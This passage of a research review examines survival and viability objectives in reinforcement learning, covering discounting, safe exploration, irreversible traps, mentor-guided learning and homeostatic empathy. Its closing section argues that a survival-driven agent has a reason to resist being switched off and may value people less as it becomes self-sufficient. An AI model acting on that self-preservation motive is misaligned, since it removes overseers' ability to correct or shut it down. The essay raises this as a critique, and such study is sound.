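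This solution works only if staying alive brings the agent enough reward. If work gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 0.995. If it gave no reward, the forager would take the food at any discount factor below 1.

### Charging the penalty earlier

A designer can also shorten the delay by penalising the agent before it fails. Massiani and colleagues call the costs that can serve this purpose dynamic indicators. From any state in the viability kernel, the expected discounted sum of these costs must be positive if the policy is unsafe and zero if it is safe. The simplest indicator penalises the agent for entering the failure set. More elaborate ones penalise it in unviable states before it fails, which lowers the penalty required.

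The size of the penalty needed depends on the delay until the first recognisable sign of failure. If the penalty is applied when the forager grabs, for example, 5.26 is enough however long the slide is. If a tilt sensor detects the slide only after five steps, the penalty has to be 8.9, whether the forager then slides for another five steps or another five hundred.

The difficulty is recognising the sign. To penalise the grab itself, the designer must already know that it leads to death, which is the information provided by the viability kernel. The designer has then looked ahead for the agent, which only has to avoid an immediate penalty. Penalising states from which the agent could still recover also does harm, because it penalises safe policies too. A homeostatic drive gives an early warning of this kind, but it is not a dynamic indicator in the strict sense, since an agent can be hungry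 and still viable.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gave the agent an earlier learning signal by making the risk of death rise gradually. The agent lived on a grid of nine squares, with a battery that lost 1% of its capacity per step and an object that recharged it. Its chance of surviving each step was highest at a charge of 60%, and fell to 0.90 at 50%, 0.41 at 30% and 0.03 when the battery was empty. The reward was the logarithm of this probability, so it dropped well before the battery ran out, and the agent learned to survive.

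Yoshida's objective averages rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting, so a danger on the last step counts as much as one on the first, but a danger one step later doesn't count at all. The method is less useful for a robot that works normally until its battery is flat, because the robot's true risk of failure gives no early warning.

### Value as a weighted sum of survival probabilities

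Under a survival reward of 1 per living step, the expected reward at step t is just the probability that the agent is still alive then. The value of a state is therefore

V(s) = S(0) + γS(1) + γ²S(2) + …

where S(t) is the agent's health over t steps under its policy. Without the discount factor this would be its expected lifetime. Multiplying V(s) by 1 − γ gives the probability that the agent is alive at a randomly chosen moment, which falls on step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. On average, that moment is 9 steps away for γ = 0.9 and 99 steps away for γ = 0.99. So an agent that maximises a survival reward is maximising its health over a random horizon, and the discount factor sets how long that horizon tends to be.

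This explains why, at γ = 0.9, a survival reward favoured the steady policy's constant 1% risk over a single 30% risk at the start, although the single risk gives a longer expected lifetime. The preference switches when γ exceeds about 0.976, even though the agent's information about both policies stays the same.

For the forager, a survival reward gives living a higher value than grabbing at every discount factor, but the difference is only γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ), where k is the number of steps in the slide. With γ = 0.9, living forever is worth 10, which is 8.1 more than grabbing if the slide takes one step but only 0.046 more if it takes fifty. An agent that could calculate the values exactly would choose correctly in both cases, but one that had to learn them would need to estimate both to within about a quarter of one percent to be sure of choosing correctly after a fifty-step slide. A survival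 objective can therefore rank the actions correctly while the difference between their values is too small for an agent to learn easily.

Long delays are also hard to learn about because most algorithms bootstrap, and small errors can compound over many steps. *SVL* describes a method that avoids bootstrapping by modelling the distribution of the time until an event. It fits a hazard model to recorded trajectories, including those that stop before the event happens, and calculates the value as a discounted sum of survival probabilities. Combined with hierarchical policies, the method matched or beat strong alternatives on standard offline benchmarks, with the largest gains on the longest and most complex tasks.

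*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces learning values to estimating survival probabilities, assuming that every goal state is absorbing. Here "survival" means that the agent has not yet reached a goal, so a good policy keeps survival short. The same calculation works when the event is death, except that longer survival is then better.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that can fail on the way to a goal, and counts visits to the goal only if they happen before the first failure. A common training technique picks a later state from a recorded run and treats it as if it had been the goal. If the algorithm normalises within each run, it can lose information about survival, because a run that failed after three steps can count as much as one that lasted for hundreds. The paper proves that weighting runs by their "survival mass", a discounted measure of how long they last,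 corrects this distortion.

### Violations that shorten the horizon

Milosevic and colleagues' stochastic decision horizons penalize an agent as soon as it breaks a limit, by multiplying its present and future rewards by the continuation probability α. If grabbing were a violation with α below about 0.47, the forager would get less than 4.74 for it and would retreat, however long the slide was.

But if the first violation comes at the end of the slide, the forager has no future reward left to lose, so the violation doesn't reduce its return and it still grabs. Shortening the horizon after a violation works if the violation signal comes at or before the last point at which the agent can change course, but it doesn't make the agent plan further ahead.

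The formal problem is to maximise the expected reward at the random moment used above for the survival reward, subject to a minimum probability that the process is still continuing then. Milosevic and colleagues show that enforcing this constraint with a multiplier η has the same effect as adding η to every reward before α reduces it. A constant reward is therefore an incentive to survive. If the reward is 1 minus a penalty for effort, the 1 provides that incentive even when η is zero.

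The choice between the two termination rules affects how much the agent loses through a violation. Under the absorbing-state rule, a violation reduces both the agent's reward and its later penalties for departing from the reference policy. Since the expected penalty in a state is never negative, reducing these penalties benefits the agent, much as death benefits an agent whose rewards are negative. Under virtual termination, the agent loses reward but its penalties are not reduced.

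The main experiments used three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The violations were straying from the target speed, hitting the ground with more than 1.3 times body weight, straining a joint and activating too many muscles. The researchers measured realism as the share of the gait cycle within one standard deviation of human movement. The virtual-termination version came within two percentage points of a specialised method on all three humanoids. On the most complex one, it reached its best result after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the specialised method. The absorbing-state version reached almost 90% realism on the simplest humanoid, compared with 76% for the other two methods, but its results varied more between training runs.

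In a smaller test more relevant to the claim about foresight, Milosevic and colleagues trained the 22-muscle humanoid to improve its survival value alone. It did worse at the task and survived no longer than it had with the original reward, 1 minus effort, probably because that reward already included the survival incentive.

Milosevic and colleagues also tested both versions on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, which limits the total cost of violations. Both greatly reduced violations compared with an unconstrained method, and virtual termination gave the best overall trade-off between reward and violations. In one navigation task, neither met the cost limit after a million steps, though the absorbing-state version did after three million. They say the method discourages unsafe actions but does not rule them out. In all these experiments, the violation signal comes on the step when the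 agent breaks the limit, so the results provide little evidence about harm that appears long after the mistake.

### The noisy room

The best evidence about the discount factor itself comes from an experiment that varied the four rooms in which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested MOP. They made one room noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square or left it where it was. A positive β makes such a room attractive, and the agent spent more time there as β increased.

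As γ increased, however, the agent spent less time in the noisy room, because it couldn't reliably reach food there and a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the choices it would lose by starving. The form of the objective stayed the same, and the agent always had an exact model of the rooms. For a given β, changing only the discount factor could turn attraction to the noisy room into avoidance.

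A high discount factor doesn't guarantee a long life, though. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also made the cart's pushes sometimes fail on half of its track. With γ = 0.99, the cart spent more time on that half as β increased, which shortened its life considerably for some settings. The simulated four-legged robot was trained with γ = 0.999. When the noise was strong enough to make it fall, it instead avoided the noisy half of its arena unless β was high, and its survival hardly changed.

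The four rooms are also a fairly easy test of foresight. Every square is within about five moves of food. Outside the noisy room, an agent that no longer has time to reach food therefore starves within about five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an event five steps ahead still has 95% of its weight.

A longer delay would matter much more. The MOP forager described earlier loses all choice as soon as it starts to slide, so the length of the slide is irrelevant. But a robot that has gone too far from its charger can keep moving freely until its battery runs out. To represent this, suppose the forager can choose between two actions at every step of a fifty-step slide, but neither can save it. With γ = 0.9, it grabs on 49.7% of its visits to Edge, compared with 1.1% before. With γ = 0.99, it grabs on fewer than one visit in a hundred million.

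### Eating for the long term

Homeostatic agents can survive for a long time without looking nearly so far ahead. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal that needed two nutrients, red and blue. In the basic version, each nutrient level fell by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of the right colour raised it by 0.1. The animal died if either level went below −1 or above 1, so it could die of overeating as well as starvation. If it survived, the episode ended after 60,000 steps, or 50 simulated minutes. The reward was the reduction in drive, minus small penalties for poor posture and effort.

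An animal at its set point that stopped eating would starve after about 6,700 steps, so even with γ = 0.99 a penalty for starvation would be discounted to about 10^-29 of its value. But a meal that corrects a deficit earns a reward immediately, so the agent only has to plan far enough ahead to walk to the next ball.

Yoshida and colleagues compared the results with studies of real animals on unbalanced diets, which have to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of another, or both. Three patterns from those studies appeared in the simulation when the researchers changed the animal's metabolism:

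- Some animals get as close as they can to their ideal intake of both nutrients.
- Others eat until the excess of one equals the shortage of the other.
- Others regulate one nutrient and ignore the other.

Giving one nutrient up to 16 times as much weight in the drive moved the simulated animals from the first pattern towards the third.

These long-term patterns of behaviour are weak evidence of long-term planning. In training, blue balls corrected a shortage of the blue nutrient, but in some tests balls of every colour contained mostly the red nutrient. The animals ate more of the red nutrient than the theory predicted, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the animals kept collecting blue balls because this had worked in training. That looks more like a learned response to a deficit than a forecast. However, the animals could not learn during the tests, and a planner with an outdated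 model could make the same mistake.

The study also provides little information about how well the animals survived. The feeding tests lasted 8,000 steps, and the averages include only the animals that lived to the end. When the researchers varied the weights, they could not report results for some diets because too few animals survived.

How much a homeostatic agent plans probably also depends on its environment. An agent surrounded by food can do well by reacting to its present needs, which may be why the foragers in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* began to plan when resources were sparse.

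### Planning without a reward

Christov-Moore and colleagues present long-horizon empowerment as a way to maintain homeostasis for as long as possible, and note that short- and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. Long-term empowerment takes a lot of computation. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, which limits ordinary empowerment to short distances and times.

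One proposal is to plan with options instead of single actions. An option is a policy that the agent follows until some condition ends it, such as "walk to the lake". In one example, a taxi driver has to complete a three-stage job ten times to earn $10. Planning one stage at a time means searching through 3³⁰ possible sequences, or about 200 trillion. If the agent can also treat a whole job as a single action, it can find the plan by searching only ten actions ahead, which gives 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million.

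Options also extend the reach of empowerment. Ringstrom and Schrater calculated how much empowerment an agent gains from having the key to a door. With single moves, the key increased empowerment only near the door, but with options it did so throughout the map.

The work builds on a self-preserving agent that Ringstrom (2022) presented as a proof of principle in *Reward is not Necessary*. The agent has internal physiological states and a position in the world, but no reward function. If it fails to look after itself, it becomes trapped in an absorbing state. It predicts how each sequence of policies would change its body and its surroundings, then chooses the sequence that most increases its empowerment. Since a dead agent has no empowerment, it has a reason to avoid internal death states that it can foresee.

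The 2025 version plans by maximising κ, the probability of reaching a goal before violating a constraint:

κ(x) = max [f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ p(x′ | x, a) κ(x′)]

The maximum is over actions a. f₁ is the probability of achieving the goal on this step without a violation, and f₂ is the probability that neither a success nor a violation occurs. There is no discount factor, so a violation 500 steps ahead reduces κ as much as one on the next step. Time matters only when choosing between actions with the same probability of success.

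This removes the problem of distant penalties losing their weight, but it doesn't by itself make the agent avoid death. If the forager's goal is to collect the 10, then κ at Edge is 1, because the forager gets the food before it dies and the calculation stops at success. The forager would need the second part of the method, which compares its empowerment before and after the plan, to detect that taking the food leaves it unable to do anything else.

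Ringstrom and Schrater's main example shows the difference between predicting danger and avoiding it. A honey badger has to fetch a key, honey and flowers and take them to a friend across a mountain range. It must collect the key first, because the smell of the other items would wake the bear guarding the key, and it must drink often enough to stay alive. The plan they present has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of violating a constraint, for example by walking into a fire. The badger can calculate these risks over a long journey, but if its priority were survival, it would probably stay by the lake, where it can drink.

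The self-preserving agent comes closest to the foresight that Christov-Moore and colleagues expect, but its forecasts come from a transition model of its body and surroundings, not from its survival drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues do suggest how a survival drive might improve such a model. When an agent predicts a threat to its integrity that it cannot immediately resolve, the resulting "stress" signals that its model or policy needs updating. This could refine the agent's existing foresight but cannot create it, because a danger that the agent doesn't predict causes no stress. A survival objective therefore rewards foresight when the discount factor gives distant deaths enough weight and the world model can predict them, but it does not create foresight if either condition is missing.

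## Learning to avoid states that can be entered only once

A world model needs information about deadly transitions, and an agent that learns purely by trial and error can get it only by dying. Suppose the forager knows nothing about the cliff, receives a penalty for entering Dead, and updates its estimate for each action from its estimate for the next state. Its first fall lowers the value of Sliding but not the value of grabbing, which the forager updated before the penalty arrived. A second fall lowers the value of grabbing. If the slide lasts fifty steps, the penalty's effect moves back one step per fall and reaches the grab on the 51st. An agent that stores its experience and replays it backwards still has to die, but only once.

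### Why standard guarantees assume recoverable mistakes

Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with some reference policy, usually the best one. A good algorithm has vanishing average regret: its loss per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. Most such algorithms try everything often enough to achieve this. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent doesn't yet know well.

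An agent can learn by trial and error in a communicating MDP because it can always get back from a bad experiment. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call this assumption ergodicity and informally describe it as a guarantee that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They complain that researchers present it as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before exploring much.

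In the "Heaven or Hell" problem from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Let the rewards be 1 and 0, starting one step after the choice. Over T steps, an agent that picks the first action with probability p loses (1 − p)(T − 1) on average if that action leads to Heaven, and p(T − 1) if it leads to Hell. One of these losses is always at least (T − 1)/2, so no learner can guarantee vanishing regret. An agent that tries to test both actions gets stuck wherever its first choice leads. A third action that kept the agent in place for a reward of 0.5 per step would avoid Hell, but an agent that always chose it would earn 0.5 less per step than one in Heaven.

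### Curiosity and destruction

One response is to judge the agent more leniently. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its policy eventually does as well as any policy could *from wherever the agent has ended up*. An agent in Hell passes this test, since all its actions are now equally good.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, and prove that, with probability one, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

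The main step in the proof is a lemma that the agent tries every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped trying one, there would be a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would never make that try, so it would be far from optimal in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 1%, this bound is about 0.7% after 500 tries.

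The other outcome, "incapacitated", is a loaded term meaning that the agent eventually has no recurring opportunity to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. But a forager that went through a one-way door into a region without cliffs would also count as incapacitated, and it would be better off by any measure of viability. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent would be destroyed, which could be very far off if the agent explores less and less.

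The obvious way to avoid this problem is to give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, the theoretical agent from the discussion of reward ranges, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring once it judges the risk too high. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% prior chance that it never gives any reward. At the start, trying the second action once and then playing safe is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and again gets nothing, a further try is worth at most about 0.455, so it stops and may miss a large amount of reward. One of the three authors recalls being bothered as a child that he could never find out whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough.

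### Being able to get home

A learner can do better if it gets some information about a danger before encountering it. Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only in ways that leave it able to return. A policy is safe at level 0.9 if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its home state with probability at least 0.9, given its beliefs about the world.

They define safety for whole policies because a list of safe actions isn't enough. A manoeuvre with a small chance of failure may be acceptable once, but it is certain to fail eventually if the agent repeats it forever. The agent must also have a single plan for returning. If it knows that exactly one of two routes leads home but has no idea which, it has only an even chance of choosing the right one.

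Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easy to check but rules out some safe exploration. They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the entropy of its map of the terrain.

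| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped exploration here, although the most cautious rover learned much less than the least cautious constrained rover. A constraint that used only the average of the rover's beliefs and ignored their uncertainty did as badly as no constraint.

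The rover could do this because it started with satellite measurements of the ground and could see nearby slopes before driving onto them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) relies on a similar assumption. Its agent starts from points it knows are safe and works outwards, visiting only places it can infer are safe from its measurements. This requires a warning sign that varies smoothly, such as the steepness of the ground, and a crevasse under fresh snow gives no such sign. Like any ban on irreversible moves, requiring a way back also rules out the harmless ones.

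### Learning from a few failures

Most practical work lets the agent die in simulation as often as learning requires. This assumes that the simulated deaths resemble the real ones. A forager trained on a rocky cliff has learned nothing about snow ledges that break off. Plaut and colleagues argue that any sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations its training left out.

If failures must be rare, the agent has to learn more from each one. Heim and colleagues estimate their safety measure, the number of viable actions in a state, with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar outputs for similar inputs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Among the actions that are probably safe, the agent picks the one whose measure is most uncertain. If it fails, the algorithm records a zero and restarts the agent in a state that it estimates to be safe.

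On a simulated hovering spaceship, the estimate was close to the truth after 250 samples, about 20 of which (8%) were crashes. A simulated runner needed 500 samples, again with 8% failures. The measure usually shrinks towards zero as the agent approaches the edge of the viable region, so the algorithm could locate most of the runner's boundary with few or no falls. Along one stretch the measure dropped abruptly, and the algorithm had to fail repeatedly to locate the edge. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for failures that are "costly but not critical", as with small legged robots.

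Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict danger instead of reward. Each time an episode ends in failure, they label the last few states with danger values that increase towards the end, and an equal number of earlier states with zero. Other networks predict the state each action would lead to, and the agent chooses the action whose predicted state is least dangerous. The agent learned to balance a pole on a cart in far fewer steps than several standard algorithms.

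The balancing task suits this method because the agent's only goal is to stay alive. The method also labels every state shortly before a death as dangerous, even if the agent could still have saved itself there. If the labels covered the two steps before the forager's fall, both Edge and Sliding would count as dangerous, and the forager would never leave Safe.

### Planning where the model is reliable

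*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses a learned model so that most of the agent's failures happen in simulation instead of the real environment. The method aims to find the finite-horizon, probabilistic form of the viability kernel. The designer supplies the failure set, so the agent doesn't have to fail to learn which states count as failure, but it must still learn which actions lead to them.

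The method uses an ensemble of seven neural networks as a model to predict the next state, and it treats the model as unreliable where the networks disagree. It then trains a safety filter entirely inside this model. The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is safe and the model is reliable. If either condition fails, the simulated run ends with a penalty of 100, so the filter learns to treat unfamiliar states as if they were unsafe. The filtered agent next collects real experience near the edge of what the model covers. This experience improves the model, and a new filter then allows the agent to go further.

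The method was tested on two benchmarks. In the first, a cart with a pole on top has to get close to the end of its track without hitting the end or tipping the pole more than about 24 degrees. The method failed at most once in each of ten training runs. In the second, a simulated two-legged walker with six controls has to move forward while keeping its height and lean within limits. On both tasks, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of the three methods it was compared with. It earned at least as much reward as the two designed for safety, but less than the one that ignored safety.

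These counts leave out the initial data, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. The cart's data came from a stabilising controller and the walker's from a partly trained walking agent, both with many random actions mixed in. The comparison between methods is still fair, since the others got the same amount of uncounted experience. But the results show how safely an agent can add to a large existing set of experience, and the walker's initial data was 100 times the 40,000 steps it gathered in each later round.

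### Asking a mentor for help

An agent that recognises unfamiliar territory can also ask for help. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor instead, with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain from exploring. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. However, this guarantee again compares Mentee with the mentor starting from whatever state Mentee has reached, so it doesn't rule out an earlier fatal mistake.

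Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result. Their agent acts without resets in an MDP with infinitely many states, some of which it can never leave. Before each action, it can ask what the mentor would do in the current state. It never observes rewards. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each runs separately from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, regret is T − 1.

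Since the agent never sees the same state twice, advice is useful only if it carries over to similar states. The local-generalisation assumption says how well it does so:

‖P(s, m(s)) − P(s, m(s′))‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a. The left side is the largest change in any outcome's probability when the agent in state s takes the mentor's action for s′ instead of m(s). With L = 2 and two states 0.01 apart, taking that action changes the probability of any outcome, including death, by at most two percentage points.

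The agent first predicts the mentor's action. It then finds the nearest earlier state where it needed help and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is within distance ε of the current one, the agent acts on its prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor says. It also asks at random moments to keep improving its predictions.

The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

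1. Known algorithms can predict a mentor's actions with few mistakes if they see the right answer after every step and the mentor's policy comes from a known, reasonably simple class. The first reduction reveals the answer on only about k of the T steps, which multiplies the bound on mistakes by roughly T/k.
2. The second adds the distance check. The agent now acts on a wrong prediction only near a state where that action was right, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe.
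3. The third shows that an agent with a small enough total risk of this kind visits much the same states as the mentor, and so earns nearly as much reward. Its regret is at most about T times the total added risk.

In a rough example that ignores constants and logarithms, one number describes the state and the run lasts 100 million steps. The proof then sets ε to 0.0001. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding about 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of 1%. It asks for help on about a million steps, or 1% of the run. In a longer run the agent makes more mistakes, but ε shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, so the total risk falls.

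Vanishing average regret is a meaningful safety guarantee here because the agent's run is compared with a separate run by the mentor. An agent that died early while the mentor lived on would miss almost all of the reward the mentor collected, so the probability of this has to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. However, a death near the end adds little regret, and the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If a forager's mentor grabs the food and goes over the cliff, the forager can do the same without incurring any regret.

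The guarantee becomes very weak when states are more complicated. If describing the state takes ten numbers, then by the same rough calculation the agent asks for help on about 43% of its 100 million steps. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. The measure of distance must also reflect danger. If Safe and Edge are a metre apart on the map, a measure based only on position may treat them as nearly the same place. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

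### Abstaining without a mentor

An agent without a mentor may still be able to abstain from acting. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that receives an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile for one familiar input, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

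They first show that caution is necessary. If the inputs are spread so widely that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They also show that caution isn't always enough. Suppose that every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T, and that the reward for committing is either always 1 or always 1 − LT. An agent that always abstains has a regret of T in the first case, and one that commits even once has a regret of at least LT − 1 in the second. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, that is 1,000 in the first case and at least 999 in the second. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent can't learn which world it is in without committing, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

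Learning is possible between these extremes. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on any input farther than about ln T from the familiar one, which is 13.8 for a million rounds. Within that radius, a single mistake loses at most about 13.8L, which is tolerable over a million rounds. The algorithm divides the region into small cells, commits in each until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, and abstains there from then on. If inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, average regret approaches zero, though slowly if distant inputs are common.

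The agent learns from harmful experiences that it survives, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. This reliance on survivable harm is also the main limitation for viability. Liaw and Plaut note that their model has no trap states and that a long enough run can make up for any single loss. In this model, a forager that fell off a cliff would lose some points and then receive its next input as usual. The method also works only where doing nothing is safe.

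### Whether resets leave an agent mortal

Christov-Moore and colleagues count an agent as mortal only if it has terminal states that no outside reset will undo. An agent trained through thousands of resets does not meet this condition during training. Each fall ends an episode, but a reset reliably follows, just as rescuers reliably come for the can collector. The policy then continues in an identical body and has usually improved from the experience.

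An agent that is restarted after each episode in training can still learn to behave as a mortal agent should, because its return is the same whether or not an ending is permanent. If somebody then installs the policy in a robot that nobody will restart, the robot is mortal even though the policy hasn't changed. Its viability depends on how closely the training matched the dangers it now faces.

If we instead count each simulated body as a separate agent that lives for one episode and really dies, no agent learns from its own death, and only its successors benefit.

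Success after many resets is evidence that a policy can stay alive, but not that an agent could have discovered it without being reset. Testing that would require counting every failure from the first step and never restarting the agent. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover experiment comes closest to such a test among the experiments here. A rover that drove into a crater stayed there, and the cautious rovers kept exploring because they could see a slope before they drove down it.

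## Whether agents built to survive would care for others or accept shutdown

A rover that stays out of craters protects only itself, but Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents that can die will also be cautious about drastic acts and come to care for the people and machines around them. They see this as a route to alignment, the goal of making AI systems act reliably in people's interests. But an agent that works to stay alive has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

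### From mortality to care

The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. A mortal agent learns that some losses are permanent, so it becomes cautious about irreversible actions. Simulations support this in part.
2. Its long-term survival depends on other agents, so it has a reason to keep them able to act. No experiment here tests this directly.
3. It comes to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and their distress as its own. Researchers have built this into agents and seen sharing as a result, but have not seen it arise by itself.
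4. It protects the environment that it needs to live. This is argument only.

The claim that mortal agents will be cautious has the most support, but their caution depends on having a good alternative. The cautious Mars rovers avoided craters because they had other ground to explore. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulated mouse risked capture by the cat when it was close to starving, which was sensible because it had little to lose. Mortality therefore protects less against desperate acts than against careless ones.

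An agent that values only its own future options has no reason to avoid harming another agent unless that agent is useful to it. Suppose a second forager arrives at Safe and eats half the food. Being pushed over the cliff is irreversible for the newcomer, but the first forager can still reach every state it could reach before, and now has more to eat.

Christov-Moore and colleagues think others are usually useful, because agents that pool resources and information can reach more futures than agents that fight. Suppose a forager has a 2% chance of dying at each step when alone, and a 1% chance with a companion who keeps watch. The companion doubles the forager's expected lifetime from 50 steps to 100, so the forager should give up a lot to keep the companion alive. If the companion instead eats scarce food and doubles the forager's risk of dying, the same reasoning favours getting rid of it.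 Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents can gain options in the short term by restricting others, but argue that this often backfires in open-ended worlds. That may be true of animals that need each other, but a machine that could repair itself and generate its own power would need people less as it became more capable, which is when its regard for them would matter most.

Their idea of an expanding self could avoid this problem. An agent never fully controls its own body, so control can't mark exactly where the self ends. They suggest that the boundary depends partly on how reliably the agent can predict and coordinate with something. A dependable partner could then be part of the self, much as a leg is. But a person can use a timetable to predict when a train will arrive without caring whether anyone maintains the train. The argument still needs to explain why predicting a partner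 well would lead an agent to care what happens to that partner.

### Sharing food when drives are coupled

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man looked for a reason that agents built to survive would care for others. In their simplest environment, one agent, the Possessor, has food that the other, the Partner, can't reach. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and High energy has a 10% chance of falling to Low at each step. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

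They compared four versions of the Possessor. In the coupled versions, its drive is its own deviation plus half of the Partner's.

| Version | Observes the Partner's energy | Drives coupled | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely shares |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | rarely shares |
| Affective empathy | no | yes | shares often, whether or not the Partner is Low |
| Full empathy | yes | yes | shares more selectively, when the Partner is Low |

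Being Low adds 2.94 to an agent's drive. If the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, passing the food removes half of that, or 1.47, from the coupled drive. It also gives the Possessor a 10% chance of becoming Low, which adds 0.29 on average. Without coupling, passing the food has only this second effect, even if the Possessor can clearly see that the Partner is hungry.

The result was the same in two larger environments, a row of five squares and an open field. In the field, both agents could move, and an injured agent stayed immobile until its partner fed it. Uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

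This result does not settle the argument from dependence, because it leaves open whether an agent that valued its own survival would help a partner it depended on. The Possessor's own episode ended when the Partner starved, but its reward was drive reduction, so a well-fed Possessor lost nothing when the episode ended. If it had instead received 1 for each living step, with the study's discount factor of 0.99, never sharing would have returned about 18 and passing the food every few steps would have returned 100. The Possessor would then have had a selfish reason to share. The experiment is still good evidence that observing a partner's need is not enough to produce sharing and that coupling is enough.

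Yoshida and Man also removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. The Possessor saw only the Partner's outward expression, a list of five numbers, and learned to decode it by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. On the row of squares, pairs with full empathy lasted about 2,800 steps with a trained decoder and about 1,200 with an untrained one. Pairs with a trained decoder but no coupling lasted about 340. The method relied on both agents expressing the same energy in the same way, so a robot that read people by analogy with its own body could misjudge them badly.

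In all these experiments, the designers built concern for the Partner into the objective. They chose the weight of one half, and a negative weight would have produced an agent that benefited from its partner's hunger. Designers therefore still have to add care for others themselves, although homeostasis gives them a convenient place to do so.

### A pet behind a fence

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues obtained helpful behaviour without coupling any drives. Their MOP agent maximises the entropy of its future actions and states. It shares an arena with a pet that moves at random, and the pet's position is part of the state. A lever in one corner opens or closes a fence that confines the pet but not the agent.

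When state entropy had no weight (β = 0), the fence was open about half the time, because the agent pressed the lever only to vary its own actions. When state entropy had the same weight as action entropy (β = 1), the fence was open nearly all the time. The agent used the lever less, but the pet's wandering added more variety than the agent lost. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this behaviour proto-altruistic.

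I don't think letting the pet out shows that the agent cares about it. The agent is rewarded for unpredictability, and freeing this pet adds to that only because the pet moves at random. A pet choosing evenly among nine moves adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the entropy of each step. A pet that always walked to its bowl by the same route would add nothing, so the agent would have no reason to let it out. A leaf blowing about the arena would be as good as a random pet. The change in behaviour also came from β, so it isn't evidence that mortality leads to care.

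### A mortal agent that asks for protection

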